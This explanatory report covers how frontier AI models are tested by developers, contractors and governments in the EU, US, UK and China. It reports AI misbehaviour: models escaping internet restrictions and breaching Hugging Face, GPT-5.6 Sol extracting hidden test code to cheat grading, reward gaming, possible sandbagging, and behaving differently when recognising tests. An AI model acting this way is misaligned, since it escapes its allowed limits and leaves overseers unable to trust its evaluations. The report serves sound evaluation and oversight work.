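# Who tests frontier AI models: developer self-assessment and state testing in the EU, the US, the UK and China

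## Who can test a frontier model, and what a test has to show

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Such a model can write an essay, answer a chemistry question or produce working software. With access to tools such as a web browser, it can also work as an "agent", carrying out long tasks and choosing its own steps. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model that trails the best ones by a year or less across a wide range of benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI. The US government uses a narrower category. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" by comparing its hacking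 ability with a classified threshold. A model with great skill in chemistry but little in hacking would count as frontier under the paper's definition but not under the US one.

The only practical way to learn what a frontier model can do is to try it, because nobody can yet reliably infer a model's abilities from its weights, the numbers that training produces. So a tester picks a possible harm, for instance that a novice could learn to make a toxic chemical, and turns it into tasks that someone can score. The tester then obtains a version of the model, decides which tools and instructions to give it, and runs the tasks, usually several times because the same model can answer the same question differently. Someone compares the scores with a threshold or with human performance and writes up the result, and someone (often a different person) decides whether to release the model. Each step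 involves a choice, so whoever makes the choices has considerable control over the result.

### What testers measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do in a harmful field. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both innocent and harmful uses. The company Scale AI built it with the US government's testing centre and tested about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models generally got about half the questions right, and the best got roughly 67%. Scale's researchers used these scores as a stand-in for "uplift", the help a novice gets from the model beyond what they already know. To measure uplift directly, a tester would also have to observe novices working with and without the model.

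The same questions also tested safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that keep users from a model's harmful abilities. Scale's researchers did not find the pattern they expected, in which models refuse when they see high risk and little benefit. Models that had recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most scenarios.

A propensity evaluation looks at how a model tends to behave, rather than what it can do. A tester might give an agent an ordinary computer task with internet access blocked, and record whether the agent looks for a way round the block without being asked. OpenAI saw this kind of behaviour by accident in July 2026, when its models got past restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier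 AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) treats the incident as the clearest sign that outside testers have looked too little at what happens inside developers.

### The possible testers and the legal arrangements

The developer, an outsider or the state can test a frontier model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) divides outsiders into contractors whom the developer hires and independent third parties, who still need the developer's permission and access to the model. Outsiders include non-profit evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which runs tests, and auditors, who check whether a company's practices and records match its commitments or the law. A hired outsider has less at stake in a model's success than its developer does. But Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for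 money. They cite Enron and Wirecard, where auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients missed or ignored fraud.

Governments have settled on four arrangements for testing frontier models. In the lightest, the developer chooses, runs and reports the tests, and officials rely on the developer's documents alone. US state laws such as California's SB 53 work this way, and the EU's AI Act mostly does too.

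In the EU, the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, has the legal power to send a provider a binding request for information and, if the reply is insufficient, to evaluate the model itself. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the office sent its first formal requests late that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

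China makes testing part of a filing procedure (*bei'an*) that every public generative AI service must complete. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the procedure.

Under access by consent, a government body tests a model that the developer has agreed to hand over. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), created in 2023, works on this basis and often tests models before their release. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluates models for safety and capability. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, handles the classified hacking tests under the June order. That order provides for voluntary access of up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted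 partners, and it expressly creates no power to license or block a model.

### Six questions about any test

A company or ministry that announces a model has passed its tests might be answering any of six questions, and evidence that settles one can be nearly useless for another.

1. Did the tester run the tests it reports, and report them truthfully? The evidence lies in records: logs of the runs, the plan that staff wrote beforehand, the results that never reached the published version. Testing the model afresh does not settle the matter, since an outsider who gets a different score may simply have used different prompts. Surveying practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model, often omit the method and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators. A reader of such a card cannot tell whether the company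 softened or withheld a bad result.

2. Is the tested version the one in use? After a test the company can change the model, the instructions it runs under or the filters around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside testers another look. An answer takes a record of changes, some way to match the tested copy with the running one, and fresh tests after any important change.

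3. How capable is the model in a dangerous field? Success is strong evidence, since a model that breaks into a realistic test network has shown that it can. Failure is much weaker evidence, because the tester may have stopped too early or supplied poor tools. The answer therefore depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, and on whether the tester could use a version without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add that more capable systems may become likelier to underperform on purpose.

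4. Do the safeguards hold? For this the tester needs the product as customers meet it, filters included, and has to attack it. One successful attack proves that there is a hole, though its importance depends on how much skill and time the attack took. A hundred failed attacks leave open the hundred-and-first. Brundage and colleagues recommend the methods of penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their own systems: the testers improvise and chain small weaknesses together, where a checklist would send them past each weakness in turn.

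5. How does the model behave unprompted? A harmful act that nobody requested may turn up once in a thousand runs, or only during long tasks, so the evidence has to come from many transcripts in realistic settings. Even these can mislead. A model may recognise that someone is testing it (evaluation awareness) and behave differently for that reason. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check for deception and similar conduct throughout a model's lifecycle, which a single round of tests before launch cannot do.

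6. What happens inside the company before release? Developers use their best models in their own research before customers see them, and most outside testers reach a model only through an interface that takes queries and returns answers. No number of queries will reveal who reviews an alarm or which systems an internal agent can reach. In March 2026 METR tried another way. As Charnock and colleagues relate, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.

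Some of these needs conflict. Capability tests require safeguards to be off, while safeguard tests require them to be on. A low score on the public product could therefore mean either that the model lacks the skill or that a filter blocked the answer. The question about company practice hardly concerns the model, so a regulator could have a complete and accurate set of test scores and still not know whether anyone was monitoring the AI agents running inside the company.

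### The developer as tester

The company that trained a model knows it best. Its staff have every version, including those never released to the public. They can test during training, consult the engineers who built the model, and fix the problems they find. Other testers have only some of these advantages, for a limited time.

The problem with self-assessment is that the developer has an interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that pursue capability, speed and market position while also judging when their own product is too risky to release. They cite internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a review or sign off early. They compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators relied heavily on the manufacturer's own certification and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. The comparison has limits, since Boeing had detailed aviation standards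 to certify against and frontier AI has few. If anything, that difference makes self-assessment look worse for AI, because a developer chooses the test and also has a large say in what counts as passing.

Developers have reasons to test honestly. A company would rather find a flaw in its own laboratory than through an expensive incident, and business customers and insurers want reassurance. But these reasons mainly give a company an interest in knowing about a flaw. The case for telling outsiders weakens when the harm would fall on strangers or when disclosure would delay a launch while a competitor goes ahead. Even a sincere team can fail to test for the danger that matters. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink and to the limits of any developer's ability to foresee how a system will cause harm in the outside world.

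### The state as tester

Where the law provides for it, state officials can demand what a contractor has to request, and fine a company that refuses. They can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and hacking that a company lacks, and apply one test to several competitors. They can also keep their test questions private. Max Fenkell, a policy executive at Scale AI, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they learn the test without acquiring the skill. Scale builds such tests and so has a stake in the argument, but the point is sound. There is also some evidence that state testing works. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and CAISI found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. Those developers cooperated, though, so these cases are little evidence of how well a state can test against a developer's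 wishes.

US regulators crash cars into walls with dummies inside, publish the data and set national standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, contrasts this with AI testing. In car safety, the cars on sale match the car that was crashed, and everyone agrees on what an injury is. Both points are disputed for frontier models, so a regulator needs far more expertise to get an equally useful answer.

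Governments are weakest in expertise. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most can recruit and keep enough specialists or match the industry's pace, and the available figures support them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in early November 2026 it still had no permanent head. Governments' authority also ends at their borders. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express) reports that the EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export-control orders.

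States also have interests in the models they test, even when they are commercially neutral. The NSA's deputy director said in August 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models", and ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* ties this to its wish to acquire and use the technology faster. The NSA therefore rates the hacking ability of models it may also use. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake.

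National rivalry can decide who gets to test. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relays a Politico story that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A US official defended the request as a way to secure American systems first. ITPro asked both companies to confirm it but had received no reply when it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A government may also want its own industry to win. The June order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might mute CAISI's findings in deference to technology companies, while others thought closer ties to the White House could bring the centre prominence and money.

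A state and a developer can both benefit from secrecy. The US testing framework is confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even disclose who took part, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. If a test under that framework found something embarrassing to both, neither would have to tell the public.

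## What limits any tester: access, elicitation and sample size

A tester who publishes everything can still get a misleading result, because the result depends on how much access the tester had to the model, how hard they tried to bring out its abilities and how many times they ran it. These limits apply to companies, contractors and ministries, although a developer testing its own model can get round more of them than anyone else.

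### The ladder of access

A tester's access to a model can range from ordinary use of the product to complete control over its internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this range into levels, each of which lets a tester establish something that the level below does not.

At the lowest level of access, testers can use only the commercial product after release, like any customer. This works well for testing safeguards but poorly for testing capabilities, because the filters stay on and query limits may keep testers from collecting enough runs for a reliable figure. Testers also find any dangerous ability too late to affect the decision to release.

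The next level is black-box access before release, in which the tester can send queries and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. How much the tester can learn depends on what else the developer provides. With the filters off and a "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests, the tester can measure dangerous abilities directly. The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, can show whether a wrong answer came from a lack of knowledge or from holding back. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version (the name suggests one without safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. This is more than outside evaluators usually get, but it is still black-box access to the model.

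Black-box testing is limited because nobody can try every input. A model could have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and a tester who never enters the trigger won't see the change. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier work that found black-box methods unreliable for detecting backdoors and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

Grey-box access adds limited use of the model's internals. The tester can fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose), which often brings out abilities that prompting does not and so gives a better idea of the worst case. The tester may also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. The tester can use these to calculate how likely a particular answer is, whereas a black-box tester would have to ask thousands of times and count how often it appears.

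With white-box access, the fullest kind, a tester can see and alter the model's internal activity and the signals that training uses to adjust it. The tester can then compute an attack instead of guessing at one, and can look for internal patterns that correspond to lying or to being under test. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that question-and-answer testing had missed. Developers always have this access but outsiders rarely do, partly because it could help a dishonest or careless tester reconstruct parts of the model. The proposed remedy is to test on the developer's premises, or through an interface that never releases the weights. That seems workable, though Charnock and colleagues concede that some of the privacy tools they would like to use must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

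Outsiders also need information and time. A tester who knows the model's standing instructions, its tools and the results of the company's own tests can tell whether the model failed because it lacks an ability or because of how the test was set up. Charnock and colleagues therefore combine model access and information in three levels, from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires "appropriate" access without defining it, and they match their levels to this requirement based on their own reading of the code.

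The code specifies at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but actual periods have been much shorter. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the biology evaluator SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra in 2026, received four, and narrowed its assessment to fit. With so little time, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can seldom build new ones or repeat runs that went wrong. A longer period delays the launch, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the tester's report may describe a version nobody will use.

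None of these levels of access lets a tester examine the company's own conduct. METR wrote in its GPT-5.6 Sol report that outsiders need to check whether models are merely getting better at evading the company's monitoring, and that a traditional pre-release test cannot do this because the check "requires deep access to internal systems".

### Why a capability score is a floor

Even with the safeguards off, a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, since someone with better prompts or more patience might get further. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

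The gap between the floor and a model's true ability varies a great deal. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by AISI staff, measured the effect of one part of elicitation, the computing budget. Tests normally cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may use on a task. The researchers raised the cap to between 5 million and 30 million tokens, let the model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of room, and allowed it to submit answers repeatedly. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks.

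Raising the token budget from the usual 1 million to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That figure is rough, because it rests on 12 problems and its spread of 11 points is almost as large as the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, which collects expert questions from many subjects, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. But nearly doubling an already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, added 0.3 points, as did using about 600 times the usual budget on the medical benchmark HealthBench. A tester who used only the usual budgets would have underrated the models badly on the first two benchmarks and hardly at all on the other two, and could not have told from the low-budget scores which benchmarks were affected.

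The token budget has mattered most in tests of hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests that estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the estimate for the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted line of progress is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a government that tested with a small token budget would underestimate both how good the models are and how fast they are improving.

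The pattern arises because agents in AISI's data need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer, so a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. These are likely to include the most harmful ones.

Elicitation also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, which can matter as much as the budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the problems on a software benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. The paper notes that this is one model, now old, on one benchmark, but two honest testers could still have reported scores that differed by almost a factor of two.

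Whether a test result is a sound lower bound on a model's capability depends on how testers define success. McFadyen and colleagues counted most tasks as solved if any one of up to 999 submissions was correct, and in half of the runs they told the model after each attempt whether it had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. The feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked. A novice trying to make a toxin mostly gets no such signal, so a model that produces the right recipe among thirty wrong ones has not helped that novice much. A score from a generous protocol can therefore be a lower bound on what a model can produce and still overestimate how useful it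 would be to someone.

Testers also cannot reliably rule out that a model is deliberately underperforming. Changing the model, for instance by training it further, sometimes exposes this. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that some concealment can go undetected by every behavioural test of the unchanged model.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a rule that few readers would ask about. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, on which the model succeeds half the time. Its software tasks use hidden checks to decide whether the work is correct, and GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to cheat the checks. In some tasks it included code in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted the hidden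 source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run with the same setup.

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), because it left no data for several of the long tasks that provide most of the information. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. All three estimates came from the same model and transcripts.

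Each rule has a flaw. A model that takes a shortcut may have been able to do the task properly, so scoring the run as a failure could understate its skill. Scoring the run as a success credits the model with software engineering it never did, although finding the hole in the test is a kind of hacking skill. Discarding the runs removes the hard tasks on which cheating was presumably most likely. METR declined to treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

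It still had to reach a judgement, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the highest risk threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own framework. The grounds were the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may well be right. But the outside test had in effect failed to settle the question it was for, and part of what replaced it was evidence from the developer. (OpenAI also had a right to review METR's text, which bears on the independence of outside evaluators.)

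Other testers face the same difficulty. The Decoder reports that models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in AISI's hacking tests without being prompted to. Testers who report an agent's capability score now also need to report how often the agent cheated and what they did about it.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

A few successes are enough to show that a model has a capability. But when testing safeguards and behaviour, testers often need to estimate how rarely something goes wrong, and the number of runs limits what they can learn, however well they prompt the model.

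Say a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen none wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to take the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a tester sees no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure.

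If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs and a tester does 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. About nine in ten such testers would accurately report finding no failures. If the product then handled a million conversations a day, the failure would occur about 100 times a day. The same limit applies to a regulator's fixed sample of questions, such as the one in China's filing procedure, and to a company's internal tests.

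Large samples also make thorough elicitation harder. At 50 million tokens per run, the budget at which AISI saw the longest horizons, 30,000 runs would use 1.5 trillion tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times in each condition. That is a reasonable number for measuring ability but far too few for measuring a rare event. A tester with four days has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones.

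Three hundred clean runs are often weaker evidence than the formula suggests. If they are ten prompts run 30 times each, the tester has learned a lot about ten situations and little about any others, because repeated runs of one prompt are not independent samples. If the graders spot only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also holds only for the kind of situation tested, so 300 invented scenarios may be a poor guide to real use by millions of people.

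*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this last problem. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, take conversations that users had with an earlier ChatGPT model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and let the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour (20 in the main test), and the share of bad replies is their forecast. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases. It set a detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or three in 100,000, which is the bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations with no misbehaviour.

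The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, only slightly better than chance.

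There are two large reservations about this method. For GPT-5.4, the one release where the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, it was no more accurate than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment, including its tools, and the real one. This is a reason for caution about forecasts for agents, which do most of their work through tools.

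Only the developer has its users' conversations, so the method favours self-assessment. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found the forecasts weaker but still informative, so outside testers could start with public data. Log-probabilities would also help, because a tester who can specify the dangerous answer in advance can calculate a probability of one in 10,000 without waiting for the model to produce that answer. This is much harder for a harmful act that could take many different forms.

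### When the model recognises the test

More runs reduce the error that comes from chance, but not the error that arises when a model behaves differently because it is under test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple proof. In its example, one model misbehaves in every test and never in ordinary use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. In an equal mix of test-like and ordinary situations, both models misbehave 50% of the time on average, however many runs there are. A tester can tell them apart only by scoring the two kinds of situation separately.

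Testers worry about the opposite case, in which a model behaves well under test and worse afterwards. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example with invented figures. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims it will scheme in at most 10% of real cases. If recognising the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, so the model passes the test but exceeds the 10% limit in use.

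The most direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from work that OpenAI published in 2025 with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, became more common when the researchers suppressed passages of the models' written reasoning that considered whether they might be in a test, and less common when the researchers inserted such passages. Training the models against covert behaviour made it rarer, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that part of the apparent gain in safety may therefore be a gain in spotting tests.

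Measurements from 2026 show that test recognition has become common, though the measured rate depends on where the tester looks. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. It found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. The rate was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to let it use. A black-box tester cannot see these internal signs, and the rate tends to be lower in what models write. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 remarked on being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. These figures come from different tests, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

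Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared two signs that a model recognises a test, its internal activity and its written remarks. They took six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and built a probe, a simple calculation on a model's internal activity, to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. At its best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 in all six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then used another model to check the six models' answers to 1,000 honesty-test prompts for remarks about being tested, and found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The two measures were only weakly related across individual prompts, with a correlation below 0.19. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity in the direction the probe had found, remarks about testing became more frequent,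 so the internal signal does have some influence on what the model writes. But a score of 0.7 is modest, and the probe may be picking up differences in style between benchmark questions and real chats as well as any awareness of being tested.

Developers' system cards typically report how often a model remarks that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that these rates may not be reliable. A model that never mentions the test might have failed to notice it, or might have noticed without writing it down.

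The effect on behaviour is also less settled than the OpenAI and Apollo result suggests. The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who added and removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the answers changed little or not at all. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that steering a model's awareness of tests does shift its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift vary between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It measured awareness in open models in six ways and the results barely correlated, which suggests that researchers have been using one name for several things. These studies also used open models and different tasks, whereas OpenAI and Apollo worked on frontier systems. The evidence does not justify concluding that awareness always makes a model look better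 than it is, but it would be a worse mistake to assume that it never does.

Heidari and colleagues, citing an Anthropic document, report that one outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. The evaluator's decision was honest, but such decisions would complicate any law that requires a test result before release.

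Testers can at least measure awareness as part of the test. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI collects records of real use and asks the model to distinguish them from test records. Separately, another model scans the test transcripts for unprompted signs of suspicion, and people review what it flags. According to the study, a test remains a fair guide if the task itself arouses suspicion, because the same task would do so in real use. Clues that exist only in the test, such as an unrealistic file system or an oddly empty inbox, make it less reliable. Williams and colleagues remove many of those clues by replaying real conversations. In their study, the models showed awareness about as often as in live traffic and far less often than in traditional tests.

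### Is the tested model the deployed one?

All of this assumes that the tester had the right model, and testers usually rely on the developer's word for that. METR relied on OpenAI's description when it reported that it had tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Versions that share a name can differ in ways that matter. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. An outsider could compare how the tested copy and the public product answer the same questions, but answers vary from run to run, and a filter or a change in the instructions could produce a difference without any change in the model.

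*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the developer's word with a proof. The method uses a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. A chip inside can sign a statement of exactly which software the enclave is running, using a key that nobody can extract.

First, the developer and the auditor each check that signature. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The test runs inside the enclave, and the software computes hashes of the weights, the program and the questions. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number in the original. The enclave signs a statement linking these hashes to the score and publishes it in a public log. When a customer uses the model,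 the developer loads it into an enclave again. That enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the log, stops if they differ, and otherwise sends each answer with a signed statement that the answer came from the model that received that score.

If the scheme works, the developer cannot train on the questions, because it never sees them, and cannot swap the model afterwards without the customer being able to notice.

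Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a model far smaller than a frontier model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compressed to fit in the enclave's memory. It scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. They put the cost of using ordinary processors at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, and the enclave roughly doubled it. Their prices per 100,000 tokens were $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor, a factor of nearly 50. They expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. But when they wrote, such enclaves could not span several processors, and the largest models need more than one.

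Better hardware would still leave gaps in the proof. Everyone has to trust the maker of the secure chip, in this case Amazon, and Schnabl and colleagues list several published attacks on enclaves of this general type. If a model is too large and the developer compresses it for the audit, the enclave can prove that the small version came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. The seven-point gap on the knowledge test is a reason to doubt that they do.

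The fingerprint also covers only the model and the test, not the rest of the product that customers use. New instructions, tools or filters around the same model will leave the signature valid unless the enclave measures those too. Customers who reach the model outside an enclave get no proof, and neither does anyone who wants to know which models the company's own staff are using. Most importantly, a valid signature can establish that this exact model got this exact score, but not that the test was useful. The questions may have been too easy, the token budget too small, or the model may have recognised the benchmark.

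## Developers testing their own models under EU and US state law

In the EU, California and New York, the company that builds a frontier model also chooses the tests, runs them and judges the results. Officials receive documents about the tests. The laws differ in how much those documents must contain, when officials see them and how large the fine for lying in them can be.

### The EU's testing duty

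The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, either because a model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required these providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes attacking the model to find its weaknesses and documenting the attempt. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack.

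Article 55 names no particular test and sets no pass mark. The detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. Much of the chapter will have been familiar to those developers. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with leading companies' existing voluntary commitments.

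The Code is voluntary too. A company that signs can rely on it to show that it complies with Article 55 until a harmonised European standard replaces it. A company that complied with such a standard would be legally presumed to have met its duties. The Code carries less legal weight, because its opening objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

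A developer that did not sign the Code still has every duty in Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the article does not define "adequate". Meta, for example, would have to persuade officials that its own tests reflect the state of the art, and the officials would probably compare those tests with the Code. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but a company with good lawyers might still prefer the vaguer duty.

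Enforcement started a year after the duties took effect. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### One model through the Code

When a company that has signed the Code trains a model more capable than any it has sold before, it first needs a framework, a document on how it manages systemic risk. For each risk, the company defines tiers, mainly by capability, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and who is responsible for them. It also estimates when it will reach any tier that none of its models has reached. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

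During training, the company runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, for instance each time it has used a certain amount of computing power. These tests do not have to meet the Code's quality standard, but a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment. Either way, the company must complete a full assessment before release.

The full assessment starts with a list of risks. The Code makes four compulsory:

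- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of powerful decision-makers

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to democratic processes or critical infrastructure, and write scenarios for each risk it identifies. For cyberattacks, it might describe a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks.

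The company then analyses each risk. Staff collect evidence that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, and test the model itself. They can use question sets, benchmarks, simulations, studies of how much the model helps novices, or other methods, but some testing must be open-ended so that staff can find behaviour they did not expect. They use this evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

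Next the company compares its findings with its own risk tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability, the model improves later or someone bypasses the safeguards. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead and must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

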